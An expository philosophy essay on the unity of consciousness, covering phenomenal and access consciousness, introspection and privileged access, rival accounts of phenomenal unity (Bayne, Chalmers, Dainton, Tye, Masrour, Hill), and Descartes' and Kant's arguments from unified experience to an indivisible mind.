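# The unity of consciousness and what the first-person perspective can show about the mind

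## Consciousness, subjects and the first-person perspective

The unity of consciousness is the way a person's experiences at any one time seem to belong together in a single experience. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) give the example of someone who sees a red book and a green tree, hears birds singing, and feels a faint hunger, a sharp pain in the shoulder and a certain melancholy, while thinking about the nature of reality. Each of these experiences could occur without the rest. The book would look just as red if the birds fell silent. Yet the person seems to have one experience, of which the redness, the song and the pain are aspects.

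Such a moment raises the questions of what makes it a single experience, if it really is one, and what the person can learn about the mind simply by having it. Philosophers have drawn strong conclusions from the apparent unity of experience. Descartes thought it showed that the mind is indivisible and therefore immaterial. Others hold that consciousness must be unified, and a few have argued that there is only one subject of experience and that everyone is that subject. Assessing these claims requires care with a few terms, some of which have more than one use.

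### What it is like

The word "consciousness" has several meanings, and here it means experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if being in it feels some way to whoever is in it or, in the usual phrase, if there is "something it is like" to be in it. Feeling the pain in the shoulder is one such state, and hearing the birds is another, which feels quite different. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, but there is nothing it is like to have that belief at the time.

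Bayne and Chalmers distinguish phenomenal consciousness from what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for verbal report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. Someone who sees a book, for example, can mention it, work out who left it there and reach for it. In ordinary life the two kinds of consciousness nearly always occur together, but they are different notions, because access consciousness concerns what a state does and phenomenal consciousness concerns how it feels. One could know exactly what information a system can report and use without knowing what it is like to be that system, or whether it is like anything.

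Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay gave the phrase "what it is like" its place in these debates. Nagel (2024), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, a reissue of the essay with a new preface, counts an organism as conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, "something it is like for the organism". Bats make a good example because hardly anyone doubts that they have experience, yet their main sense is unlike any human one. Most bats perceive by echolocation, emitting high-frequency shrieks and using the reflections to tell distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as precisely as people do by sight. For Nagel, imagining oneself with webbed arms, poor eyesight and a habit of hanging upside down in an attic shows only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Human imagination draws on human experience, and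 adding to or subtracting from that experience cannot produce the bat's.

This matters for science because, on Nagel's account, facts about experience embody a particular point of view, and only a creature similar enough to take up that point of view can fully grasp them. Physical facts can be understood from any point of view. A Martian without sight could understand the rainbow as a physical phenomenon, since the rainbow is external to the point of view from which people see it and can be studied in other ways. Physical explanation usually succeeds by leaving the human point of view behind in this way. But when experience itself needs explaining, leaving the point of view behind seems to mean leaving out what was to be explained.

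Readers have often drawn more from Nagel's argument than it supports. Nagel insists that the point of view he describes is a type, not one individual's private possession. One person can often know what another's experience is like because the two are alike enough, so the bat example does not show that every mind is closed to every other. Nor does it show that consciousness lies beyond science. Nagel rejects that reading in the 2024 preface and calls for a broader science than the kind that rests on shared observation of an external reality. He also concedes that fifty years of discussion have brought no agreement, with some philosophers still expecting consciousness to fit into a materialist picture and others ready to revise the ordinary conception of consciousness.

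### Subjects, tokens and the physical facts

A subject of experience is whatever has an experience. In the opening example, that is the person who sees the book and hears the birds, but the definition leaves open whether the subject is strictly the whole human being, the brain, or something smaller or larger. It leaves this open because defining a subject as the owner of one unified set of experiences would rule out by definition that a single subject's experiences could be disunified. Bayne and Chalmers similarly point out that if "unified" means only "had by the same subject at the same time", all of a subject's experiences at a time are trivially unified, and we learn nothing about consciousness from saying so. Anyone who wants a substantive claim has to identify the subject independently of the unity. This is easy enough with healthy people but hard with patients whose brain hemispheres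 a surgeon has largely disconnected, where some philosophers find one subject with disunified experiences and others find two subjects.

The phrase "the same experience" is also ambiguous. In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman asks how many words are in a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" Two and four are both correct answers, because the note contains two word types and four word tokens. A type is a kind that can occur many times, and a token is one particular occurrence. Pain is likewise a type, and the pain in this person's shoulder this morning is a token of it. Two people who sit in the same garden and hear the same birds may well have experiences of the same type. Whether they could ever share a token, so that a single hearing of the birds belonged to both of them, is a far stranger question. An argument from "your experience is just like mine" to "your experience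 is mine" moves from type to token, and it needs a premise to justify that step.

Physicalism is the view that the physical facts fix all the facts, including those about experience. David Lewis illustrated what "fix" means here with a dot-matrix image, an example borrowed by an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physicalism. The image may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and no two images could differ in their symmetry without differing somewhere in their dots. Physicalists think that a pain in the shoulder depends in the same way on the state of the body and brain, and perhaps of their surroundings.

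A physicalist may say that pain, the type, is identical to one type of brain state, or may say only that each token pain is some physical token or other. The claim about types is riskier because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, it seems to rule out the same psychological state in creatures with very different biology. Many physicalists therefore claim only that mental states depend on physical states in some way short of identity. Their main positive argument is about causes. Whatever happens in the physical world has a physical cause, if it has a cause at all. Beliefs, desires and perceptions cause human actions, which happen in the physical world. So beliefs, desires and perceptions are themselves physical. The argument also assumes that actions do not regularly have two complete causes at once, one physical and one mental, and a dualist can dispute this. Nagel's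 bat example challenges physicalism but does not refute it, since the physical facts might fix what it is like to be a bat even if no human being could see how.

### Introspection and privileged access

Introspection is the way a subject forms judgements about its own current mental states, whatever the mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), the process must at least be directed at the mind, at one's own mind only, and at what is happening now or happened a moment ago. Someone who sees in a mirror that he looks angry learns about his own present state, but not by introspection, because he could learn about anyone's anger that way. Knowing that one was thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk does not count either, although noticing that one now has a vivid memory of doing so may.

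Philosophers often say that introspection gives each person "privileged access" to his or her own mind, and the phrase can mean at least three things. It can mean exclusivity, in that only the person in pain has this route to the pain. It can mean security, in that judgements made by this route are less open to error than others, or even cannot be wrong. Or it can mean revelation, the thesis that having an experience puts one in a position to know its essential nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes exclusivity from security under one heading. Winokur (2022), in *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning*, names them separately, calling self-knowledge "peculiar" when it comes by a method suited only to one's own mind and "privileged" when it is more secure than others' knowledge of one's attitudes.

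Exclusivity is the most modest of these claims and has the widest support. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that people know their own minds in much the way they know other people's, largely by attending to what they say and do. Yet even he allowed for twinges, tickles and silent soliloquies that no onlooker could detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection infers from concessions like this that there must be some uniquely first-person process. How deep the exclusivity goes is less clear. David Armstrong likened introspection to a scanner in the brain. On his account, each person's scanner takes in only that person's states merely because of how it is wired, and different connections would in principle let one person scan another.

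In *Varieties of Privileged Access*, Alston (1971) used the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief to define several grades of security in a person's knowledge of their own mind. A person is infallible about some matter if merely believing something about it guarantees that the belief is justified and true. A person is omniscient about it if they know every truth of the relevant kind. They are incorrigible if nobody else could show them to be mistaken, and self-warranted if their beliefs on the matter are always justified, though some may be false. The claim that you cannot be wrong about your own pain is easily confused with the claim that nobody else could prove you wrong about it, but only the first rules out error.

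Examples suggest that exclusive access to one's own mind does not make one's judgements about it secure, though not all of these examples involve introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-knowledge describes Kate, who trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he says that she doesn't. Kate is wrong about her own mind because she took someone else's word for it, so her case does not show that introspective judgements can be wrong. Alston gives a better example, in which a mother keeps her daughter from going out in society because she fears that the girl will become a rival. She sincerely denies this and says that she only wants to protect her daughter from harm. The mother has a way of knowing her own thoughts and feelings that nobody else has, and presumably she has used it, yet the people around her may be right about her motive when she is wrong.

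Her mistake concerns a desire, however, and a defender of security can retreat to sensations, where Alston thought the position stronger. But a tense patient in a dentist's chair might feel the touch of a cold instrument, judge for an instant that it hurts, and then realise that it was only cold. Her judgement looks false, even though nobody else felt the touch. The defender may answer that there really was a flash of pain, and it is hard to see what would settle the matter. The example is backed, though, by a general argument that Alston lists among the substantial ones against infallibility. To judge that a sensation is a pain, a person has to bring it under a concept, and she can do that badly even when she is the only one who feels it.

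Revelation, the thesis that introspection shows us the nature of our experiences, is a stronger claim still. *Cognitive Phenomenology*, a post on the Brains blog, gives a useful example. A person may be able to tell by introspection that it looks as if there is a computer on the desk. Relationalists believe that the computer itself is part of what makes the experience feel as it does. Their opponents disagree, and more introspection cannot settle who is right. Similarly, we can see that a tomato is red without seeing what redness is. Even if nobody could ever be mistaken about being in pain, it would still be an open question whether pain is a state of the brain.

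Against this, many philosophers hold that sensations admit no distinction between appearance and reality, so that to know how a pain seems is already to know what it is. If they are right, security and revelation go together, at least for sensations. But their claim can be understood in two ways. A physicalist can accept that whatever feels like pain is pain. Revelation requires the further claim that pain has no nature beyond how it feels, which the physicalist denies.

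### First-person evidence for unity

Most of the evidence that consciousness is unified comes from introspection, which links the question of unity to the question of self-knowledge. An observer can establish that a person mentions the book and the birds in one sentence and considers both when deciding whether to go outside. This shows that information about both is combined somewhere, but that might also happen in a system with no experience. The person finds, or seems to find, by introspection that there is something it is like to see the book and hear the birds together.

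People who introspect do not all find the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) reports that Christopher Hill, however hard he tries, cannot find an experience that encompasses all the others he is having, while Tim Bayne denies that introspection fails to find one. Each has exclusive access to his own mind. If that access were also secure, one would expect them to agree, unless their minds differ or they mean different things by "an experience".

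Stronger conclusions about unity require introspection to reveal more about the mind. Descartes reported that, considering himself only as a thinking thing, "I cannot distinguish in myself any parts". He concluded that the mind has no parts and, since everything material has parts, that the mind is not material. Even if his report is entirely accurate, his failure to find parts shows that there are none only if introspection discloses what the mind fundamentally is, an assumption close to the thesis of revelation.

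Universalism, the view that all conscious beings are one and the same subject, extends the unity of consciousness beyond the single person. One argument for it appeals to the way every experience is present as "mine" to whoever has it. The evidence for this feature is what each person finds in their own case, and the feature is presumably of the same type in everyone. But universalism requires that all these experiences be present to the same individual, and introspection does not show this, because a person who introspects is not comparing individuals.

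## What it is for experiences to be unified, and whether introspection shows it

As Ruth waits on a railway platform, she sees a red train pull in, hears its brakes screech, feels an ache in her left knee, and thinks that her sister will be late again. Her experiences at this moment are unified in several ways, and philosophers who disagree about the unity of consciousness sometimes have different kinds of unity in mind.

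### Kinds of unity

Experiences have objectual unity when they present their contents as belonging to a single object. Ruth sees the red and the long, low shape as the colour and shape of one train, and she hears the screech as coming from that train, so her experiences of all three are unified in this way. Their unity depends on how things seem to her. If an echo made the screech seem to come from behind her, her experiences of the shape and the noise would lack objectual unity, even though one train caused both. If she were hallucinating the train, her experiences of its colour and shape would still have it. Bayne and Chalmers, who draw the distinction this way, note that most pairs of experiences lack objectual unity. Ruth, for example, does not feel the ache in her knee as a feature of the train.

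She does experience the train as in front of her and the ache as in her own leg, so the two fit into one space. This kind of fit between the contents of experiences is called representational unity, and it comes in degrees. In *The Phenomenal Field*, the opening chapter of his 2010 book on the subject, Tim Bayne counts objectual unity and consistency as forms of it. Someone looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion sees its two lines as unequal while judging them to be equal, and her conscious states are to that extent less integrated. The failure is much worse in people with integrative agnosia, who no longer experience objects as coherent wholes, though Bayne sees every reason to suspect that their experiences still belong together in some more basic way.

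Experiences have subject unity when they belong to the same subject, as Ruth's do. Access unity concerns what she can do with them. She can tell a stranger that the train is in and that her knee hurts, and she can use both facts together in deciding to take the lift. For Bayne and Chalmers, two states are access-unified when the subject is access-conscious of the conjunction of their contents. Ruth need not mention both facts, so long as she could.

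Phenomenal unity is distinct from the other kinds. There is something it is like for Ruth to hear the screech, something it is like for her to feel the ache, and something it is like for her to hear the screech while feeling the ache. Bayne takes this joint character to be fundamental and thinks that any description of Ruth's consciousness that omitted it would be incomplete. All five kinds of unity occur together on the platform, so it takes an unusual case to show that one can occur without another.

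In a 1960 experiment, George Sperling showed people twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a quarter of a second. When he asked them to report the whole array, they got between four and five letters right on average. In other trials, a tone sounded just after the letters vanished, and its pitch indicated which row to report. People then managed about three of the four letters in that row. They could not have known which row the tone would pick, so for a moment they must have had something like nine letters available, though they could never report nine. Bayne and Chalmers conclude that the viewers had access to any one row but not to all three together, because only a limited amount can pass from seeing to reporting at a time. They allow that the data have other explanations, such as that the viewers had access to the whole array but lost it while reporting. But a mind with such a bottleneck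 is at least coherent, so access unity can fail. Phenomenal unity need not fail with it, because there was presumably something it was like to see the whole array, whether each letter looked sharp or was only a hazy patch.

The philosopher Alex Byrne suggested at a 2011 conference that phenomenal unity is nothing more than having two experiences at once, as Connolly, French and colleagues report in *How Should We Model the Unity of Consciousness?* If he is right, a single subject's simultaneous experiences must be unified. Elizabeth Schechter argued at the same conference that they need not be, because a patient with disconnected brain hemispheres might see a mug on the left and a pencil on the right without there being anything it is like to see both together. She may be wrong about such patients, but if her description is even coherent, unity involves more than simultaneity, and an account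 of unity must say what else it involves.

### What phenomenal unity consists in

Masrour, in *Unity, Mereology and Connectivity*, a commentary on Bayne's book, sorts theories of phenomenal unity by whether they begin with a single whole or with relations among experiences. Newton and Leibniz differed about space in the same way. Newton thought that two points lie in the same space because both are parts of one space. Leibniz thought that relations such as distance come first, and that things share a space because such relations hold between them.

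Bayne and Chalmers hold that Ruth's experiences of the screech and the ache are phenomenally unified because she has a single experience that subsumes both. Her total conscious state is the experience that subsumes all her others. They do not define "subsumes", but they offer a rough test: experience A subsumes experience B when having A and B together is no different, for the subject, from having A. Ruth's total state passes this test for the ache because it already includes the ache, so adding the ache would make no difference to her.

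Bayne and Chalmers explain why it doesn't quite work to define subsumption logically, by saying that A subsumes B whenever nobody could be in A without being in B. A shoulder pain might have a quality that is possible only alongside a splitting headache. Nobody could then have that shoulder pain without the headache, yet the shoulder pain does not include the headache. So subsumption remains undefined, and a critic can complain that "one experience including others" is hardly a different idea from "experiences had together", which it was supposed to explain.

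The best answer to the critic is that the notion of subsumption lets us infer that Ruth has a total state, which we could not infer merely from every two of her experiences occurring together. Suppose that for any two of her experiences, she has an experience that subsumes both. Then one experience subsumes the sight of the train and the screech, and another subsumes that experience and the ache. Since whatever subsumes a whole also subsumes what the whole subsumes, the second experience also subsumes the sight and the screech. Repeating this step for any finite number of experiences gives a total state that subsumes them all.

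In *Phenomenal Unity*, the second chapter of his book, Bayne explains subsumption more plainly: the total experience has the others as its parts. The taste of a strawberry, for example, has tanginess and sweetness among its parts and is itself part of everything the taster is experiencing. He counts experiences as distinct only if they differ in subject, time or phenomenal character (how they feel). He accepts the surprising consequence that someone who both sees and feels an ant crossing her skin at a certain speed has only one experience of its motion.

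On a liberal view of parts and wholes, however, any two things make up a third, so there is an entity consisting of Ruth's ache and a stranger's smell of coffee, even though nobody experiences the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the unity of consciousness argues that Bayne therefore needs to say when experiences make up a further experience. He appeals to the intuitive idea of a phenomenal field, which is very close to the idea of phenomenal unity itself.

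Bayne's book already contains part of a reply. An experience has a single subject, which excludes the stranger. And something can have experiences as parts without being an experience itself. According to Bayne, a stream of consciousness that lasts all day is not an experience, because an experience is something a person can have all at once. But on this reply, Ruth's sight and ache form a whole because she has them together. Masrour asks why we should not then say that experiences form a whole because they are unified, rather than the reverse. Kaldas (2022), in *The one and the many of experience*, finds a related tension between Bayne's insistence that the component experiences are real experiences in their own right and his insistence that the whole comes first.

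Barry Dainton starts from the relation, which he calls co-consciousness, and holds that it cannot be analysed. On his view, the screech and the ache are co-conscious, and nothing about Ruth's experience explains why. Christopher Hill objects that one should accept an unexplained relation only if doing so explains more than the alternatives do, and he doubts that accepting co-consciousness does. The objection would be stronger if the alternatives had no unexplained notion of their own, but Bayne and Chalmers leave subsumption undefined too. Dainton's position also does not make unity a mystery for science, because a relation that cannot be analysed in terms of experience might still be identical to some relation in the brain.

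William James and Michael Tye reject an assumption that Bayne and Dainton share, that there are several experiences to unify. James argued that a person's awareness of the whole alphabet is a twenty-seventh awareness, "the substitute and not the sum" of twenty-six awarenesses of single letters. He supported this with the case of twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence, none of whom is thereby conscious of the sentence. Tye holds that a person normally has just one experience, with very rich content, between waking up and losing consciousness again. He would treat Ruth's "visual experience" and "auditory experience" as incomplete descriptions of that one experience. Similarly, a man who walks home slowly in the rain takes one walk that is both slow and wet, so there are not two walks to join.

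Tye compares experiences with clouds and statues. A cloud contains collections of water droplets that are not themselves clouds, and in the same way an experience has stages that are not themselves experiences. Bayne replies that experiences are events, and that events often contain others of the same kind. For example, battles contain battles, and traffic jams contain traffic jams. If Ruth has a headache at breakfast and another at bedtime, it is also natural to say that she had two headache experiences that day. Tye can say instead that her one experience had two headache stages, but Bayne remarks that the stages then seem to be experiences under another name. Even if Tye is right that Ruth has only one experience, we can still ask what makes its stages or aspects belong together.

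Masrour proposes that experiences are unified when chains of experienced relations connect them. Ruth hears the screech as coming from the train, and this experienced relation binds the sound to the sight. She feels the ache as nearer to her than the train, which binds the ache to the sight. She may notice no relation between the screech and the ache, but a path connects them through the sight of the train. Masrour calls this a unity path, and on his account a set of experiences is phenomenally unified because a single path includes them all. This account is appealing because it explains unity in terms of something other than unity itself.

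Masrour considers a person who sees a red wall, feels sad and thinks that broccoli is healthy. It seems easy to imagine these experiences being unified with no experienced relation linking any of them, and if that is possible, his account is false. Masrour answers that people's concept of phenomenal unity takes its content from whatever phenomenal unity really is, so if unity consists in connection, the imagined case contains a hidden inconsistency. This blocks the objection but does not support his theory, because Bayne could reason the same way. Another problem is how much counts as an experienced relation. Masrour includes relations in time. If it is enough that the sadness seems to occur at the same time as the sight of the wall, the person has a unity path after all. But then this relation looks rather like the togetherness it was meant to explain.

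Hill concludes that no single relation unifies experiences. When people judge that two experiences are unified, he thinks they are responding to any of several relations, among them access unity, representational unity, competition for attention and availability to a single act of introspection. These relations resemble one another but share no common nature. The proposal fits awkward cases well. Sperling's letters are not jointly accessible, but viewers see them as arranged in one space. The sad person's three experiences have no common space, but she could report all of them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that Hill argues against particular single-relation theories, such as Bayne's and Tye's, and that their failure would not show that every such theory fails. Hill might fairly answer that repeated failures are some evidence that no such theory succeeds. But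 his account doesn't explain why relations as different as being reportable together and seeming to share a space both come with the same feeling of togetherness, if they do.

### Tye's regress

Tye also has an argument against experiential parts. Applied to Ruth, it goes like this:

1. Ruth's hearing of the screech and her feeling of the ache are two experiences.
2. They are phenomenally unified, and this makes a difference to what it is like to be her.
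3. Whatever makes a difference to what it is like to be her is itself one of her experiences.
4. So the unity between the two is a third experience.
5. The third experience must be unified with the other two. By premise 3 this further unity is a fourth experience, which must be unified with the rest, and so on without end.

Suppose Ruth hears a train while her knee is sore. If the sound and the soreness are separate experiences, something must join them. If a further experience joins them, that experience must itself be joined to the first two, and so on, so Ruth would need infinitely many experiences. Tye rejects the assumption that she has more than one experience. If she has only one, nothing needs joining and the regress never starts.

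Premise 3 looks like the weaker one. The severity of her ache makes a great deal of difference to what it is like to be her, but nobody supposes that the severity is a second experience alongside the ache. Bayne similarly treats unity as a manner of having experiences. Two piano notes struck together sound different from the same notes struck one after the other, but their being struck together is not a third note. Bayne also says of his own example, an evening in a Paris café, that the unity of his experiences was a feature of his consciousness without being an object of it. A critic may reasonably ask for more detail about what a manner of having experiences is, but the regress stops if we need not accept premise 3.

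Wiese (2017), in *How to solve the problem of phenomenal unity*, sees the regress as a counterpart of F. H. Bradley's older regress about relations. If the relation between two things is a further thing, something must relate it to each of them, and that something must itself be related in turn. Wiese suggests that replies to Bradley can be adapted to answer the regress about phenomenal unity. One such reply is that a relation is not an extra item in addition to the things it relates.

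Bayne and Chalmers's account of unity in terms of a total state faces a different regress. If the screech and the ache are unified because a total state subsumes them, the total state must presumably also be unified with the screech, and it may seem that a larger state has to subsume both the total state and the screech. Bayne and Chalmers avoid this by letting every experience subsume itself. The total state then subsumes both the screech and itself, so no larger state is needed.

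### The unity thesis and the argument from introspection

Someone who rejects all these analyses can still agree that Ruth's experiences are phenomenally unified. The unity thesis is much stronger. As Bayne states it, necessarily, for any subject of experience and any time, a single conscious state subsumes all the conscious states that the subject has at that time. The thesis is not trivial, because although someone who hears a sound and feels a pain is obviously in both states, it is not obvious that there must be something it is like to be in both.

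The strength of the thesis depends on what "subject" and "necessarily" mean. Bayne takes subjects to be human animals, which keeps counting them simple. He claims that the mechanisms of human consciousness work so that they always produce a single field, and that there is no good reason to think they have ever failed to. He does not claim that disunity is a contradiction, or even that it is against the laws of nature. Surgery or evolution might one day divide a stream of consciousness, and other species may already have divided ones. Masrour wonders what remains of the necessity if consciousness can occur without unity. In a later article, *The Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, Masrour (2020) argues that the thesis is also a poor way to express the idea that consciousness is unified by nature, because it brings in subjects. He would rather say that every experience is necessarily unified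 with some other experience that is neither a part of it nor a whole containing it. A person with two separate streams of consciousness would be a counterexample to Bayne's thesis but could satisfy this one.

Bayne and Chalmers defend the unity thesis by arguing that we seem unable to conceive of a subject who has two experiences at once with nothing it is like to have both together. They regard this as only some evidence, since humans may be unable to imagine many things that are possible. Susan Hurley weakened this evidence further by observing that if consciousness were only partially unified, there would be nothing it was like to be in that state as a whole, so nobody should expect to be able to imagine it.

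Bayne's main argument, in *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, another chapter of his book, is from introspection. If you attend to your experiences now, you will probably judge that they all belong to a single field. Bayne calls this the unity judgement. It concerns one person at one moment, and he is clear that it does not entail a thesis about everyone at all times. To reach that thesis, he needs to show that the judgement is trustworthy, that other people are like the person who makes it, and that consciousness has the same structure when nobody is examining it.

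The step to other people is the easier one, although it generalises from a single case, which is usually a bad idea. One person's love of Vegemite is little evidence of what others like. If a substance poisons one person, however, it is reasonable to expect it to poison others, because human bodies respond to poisons in much the same way. Bayne thinks the structure of consciousness is more like the poison case, since it probably depends on deep and stable features of the mind. Other people can also introspect and report what they find. He does not confidently extend the inference to infants or people with brain damage, where he would rely on behaviour. Introspection therefore gives the thesis less support in the cases where it is most open to doubt.

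### Four doubts about the argument

To judge that all her experiences are unified, Ruth seemingly needs to survey them all, and people may not be able to do that. People are poor judges of how much they take in. In an experiment by Grimes, more than half of the participants failed to notice when two cowboys in a picture exchanged heads during an eye movement, although they had been told to expect such changes. Bayne replies that noticing a change requires comparing two scenes, not just seeing them. More importantly, he distinguishes how detailed experience is from how unified it is, so a sparse experience could be perfectly unified.

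Sperling's experiment raises a harder version of the problem. Suppose that viewers see every letter distinctly but can introspect only a few at a time. A viewer could then introspect her experience of the first column or of the last, but never both together. She would have no direct evidence that the two are unified, and her failure to introspect them together might suggest that they are not. Bayne answers that she fails because the two experiences combined are too large to introspect at once. He adds that both are available to the same introspective process, which would be unlikely if they belonged to separate streams of consciousness. He would change his mind if two experiences that together fit within the capacity of introspection still could not be introspected together, but he knows of no such case. The reply is plausible, but it relies on more than direct introspective evidence. As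 Masrour suggests, working memory probably limits what anyone can introspect at once, so people may find unity only among a few experiences at a time and infer from this that the whole field is unified. In that case, the judgement that the whole field is unified rests partly on a theory of how minds are built.

Hurley's work suggests a different doubt, that disunity might be undetectable from the inside. If Ruth had two streams of consciousness, each containing both the screech and the ache, she would find the two together in each stream and judge her consciousness to be unified, exactly as she would if she had only one stream. Bayne first replies that she would need to have two experiences at the same time that feel exactly alike, and his way of counting experiences, by subject, time and character, does not allow this. He admits that other ways of counting would allow it. If the two streams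 differ in content, so that one contains the screech and the ache and the other the screech and the thought about her sister, he thinks Ruth would have introspective grounds for denying that her consciousness is unified.

It is not clear that Ruth would notice that no experience includes the screech, the ache and the thought, because she would have to compare the two streams. If the judgements she makes in each stream draw only on that stream, she finds a screech with an ache in one and a screech with a thought in the other, and misses nothing in either. Bayne has a stronger argument when he says that a bare possibility is no reason to distrust the unity judgement. Duplication would have to be common to give us such a reason. Roland Puccetti and Joseph Bogen argued that it is. They held that each half of a normal brain supports its own stream, and that surgery separating the halves merely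 reveals what was there before. Bayne replies that nobody knows how much of the processing behind consciousness the two halves duplicate, and that where they do duplicate it, they may work together as a single unit to produce one experience. So Hurley's case does not make the unity judgement improbable, but it shows that ordinary people could make the same judgement if it were false.

Hill and Bayne disagree about whether introspection finds an all-encompassing experience. The dispute is hard to resolve, but part of it may be about what to look for. If Hill expects to find one more item alongside the sounds and aches, Bayne's theory gives him no reason to expect success, since a whole is not an extra item among its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Unity of Consciousness* distinguishes the claim that unified experiences form a single experience from the claim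 that they form a single something, perhaps a field or a stream. If Hill's report that he finds no all-encompassing experience is accurate, it counts against the first claim but not the second. It would then be a problem for Bayne's analysis of unity without being evidence that consciousness is disunified.

The last doubt is that attending to our experiences may be what unifies them, just as opening a refrigerator door turns on the light. We would then find our experiences unified whenever we checked, even if they were not unified the rest of the time. Bayne replies that the refrigerator worries us only because we know that people design refrigerators this way, and that we have no comparable reason to think introspection produces unity. He suspects that the capacity for introspection arose late and was added to older mechanisms for perceiving the body and its surroundings, which already unify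 experience, even in simple creatures. He also thinks that some faint awareness of our own experience accompanies most of waking life, so introspection is less rare than the objection assumes.

Bayne thinks a modified version of this doubt is the most serious challenge to his argument. Unity might depend on some capacity that usually accompanies introspection, such as working memory or the ability to think of oneself as "I". If it depends on working memory, it should be most fragile in delirium, dreaming and the minimally conscious state. If it depends on first-person thought, it would be most likely to fail in schizophrenia and dementia. People in all of these conditions are also least able to introspect reliably, so their reports could not reveal the failure. Bayne has what he calls a hunch that unity is too basic to need either capacity. He concludes that the unity judgement gives weaker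 support to the unity thesis the further a person's condition is from ordinary wakefulness, and that the thesis should be treated as a default, "innocent until proven guilty". This seems about right for healthy, waking adults, but generous for delirious patients, about whom the unity judgement tells us very little.

### Unity over time

Ruth's experience is unified over time as well as at a single moment. Suppose the loudspeaker plays a three-note chime. When the third note sounds, she must still have the first two in some way, or she would hear three separate notes and no tune. These earlier notes have to be present to her as just past. If they simply stayed in her experience, she would hear a chord. Remembering them would not be enough, because, as Edmund Husserl pointed out, remembering a note is different from hearing it, and Ruth seems to hear the chime as a sequence.

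The disagreement about parts also arises for experience over time. Dainton holds that Ruth's hearing of the chime consists of successive experiences that are co-conscious with one another, while Tye takes it to be one experience with several contents. Masrour thinks his connectivity account has the advantage of applying in the same way across time as at a time, because people experience one sound as following another.

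Phenomenal unity over time does not extend indefinitely. Bayne gives the example of forming an intention at nine in the morning to book airline tickets at noon, and then booking them. The intention and the booking belong to the same morning's consciousness, but no single experience includes both. Each moment may be unified with the next without the first being unified with the last.

Locke held that a person extends as far back in time as her consciousness does, through memories of earlier experiences and actions. Kant objected that one subject might pass its thoughts on to another, which would then remember them as its own. If Kant is right, a continuous consciousness that remembers its whole past could have belonged to a series of different subjects, and the last one would be unable to tell.

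## The argument from a unified experience to an indivisible mind

The argument for an indivisible and immaterial mind comes from the Sixth Meditation (1641), where Descartes reasons as follows:

1. When I consider myself only as a thinking thing, I cannot distinguish any parts in myself.
2. So the mind has no parts.
3. Every body has parts, because every body is divisible.
4. So the mind is not a body.

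Descartes's Synopsis of the *Meditations* adds that we can conceive half of any body, however small, but not half a mind.

The last step is sound, since a thing with parts cannot be the same thing as one without parts. The claim that bodies always have parts needs a small change. Descartes thought that matter is always divisible, but electrons have no known parts, so a mind without parts might be a single particle. Hardly anyone believes this, and a defender of the argument can add that people are not particles.

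Descartes also needs more than phenomenal unity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies his notion of unity as singularity, which a conscious state has when it contains no other conscious state. Ruth's total experience on the platform could be phenomenally unified and still have parts, as Bayne thinks it does. Even if Tye is right that it contains no other experiences, Ruth herself could be a body with parts, just as a jury of twelve people can return a single verdict.

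The main difficulty for the argument is its step from finding no parts to concluding that there are none. Herbert Spencer and William James, for example, disagreed about whether the feeling of a musical tone has parts. Spencer observed that a listener hears separate noises when taps come no faster than about sixteen a second, and a continuous tone when they come faster. He inferred that the feeling of a tone consists of many tiny feelings, although it seems simple. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James wrote that he thought the fusion probably happens in the nerves before any feeling arises, much as rapid electric shocks to a frog's muscle produce one steady contraction instead of a series of twitches. The listener notices the same thing whichever of them is right, so her failure to notice parts cannot settle whether there are any.

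Descartes might answer that any part of a thinking thing would have to be conscious, and so could not go unnoticed. But he reached his result by considering himself only as a thinking thing. Similarly, someone who considers water only as a drink will not find the hydrogen it contains.

### Eight thinkers and a line of verse

A better argument for the same conclusion does not depend on anyone's failure to find parts. Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), called it "the Achilles" of the arguments about the soul, because it seems to withstand the closest scrutiny. Suppose that eight people each think of one word of the line "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day". None of them thinks the whole line, and it seems that nobody else does either. The argument applies this to the parts of a single thing:

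1. If a thing with parts thinks a line of verse, each part has only a portion of the thought.
2. Portions of a thought in different beings never make up a whole thought.
3. So a thing with parts cannot think a line of verse.
4. People do think lines of verse.
5. So whatever thinks in a person has no parts.

A defender of the argument has to explain why thinking differs from other things that parts do together. A cart's motion, for example, is just the combined motion of its parts. The answer, as Kant reports it, is that parts can combine to produce an external effect such as motion, whereas a thought is internal to whoever thinks it.

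James made the same point with twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence. Packing them together or having them think harder, he added, would not produce a thought of the whole sentence. Likewise, a hundred feelings crowded together would remain a hundred feelings. If a feeling belonging to the whole group did arise, it would be a hundred-and-first, perhaps caused by the others but not made up of them. James held more generally that things combine only through their joint effect on something else. Muscle fibres, for example, pull together because they are attached to the same tendon. Even water, he thought, is just hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position, and its new properties are their combined effects on other things, such as our sense organs.

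If feelings, too, can combine only by affecting something else, what do they affect? James considered a master cell in the brain, whose consciousness would be ours, but no cell has such a privileged place, and a cell is itself a collection of molecules. He thought that a soul on which the brain acts was "the line of least logical resistance", but he did not conclude that there is one. He wrote that people immediately know the state of consciousness, not a soul that has it. He therefore left the soul out of his psychology and said only that each state of consciousness, a whole without parts, corresponds to the entire activity of the brain at that moment. He admitted that this formula has a problem if only the molecules are real, because "the entire activity of the brain" is then just a name for what many molecules are doing.

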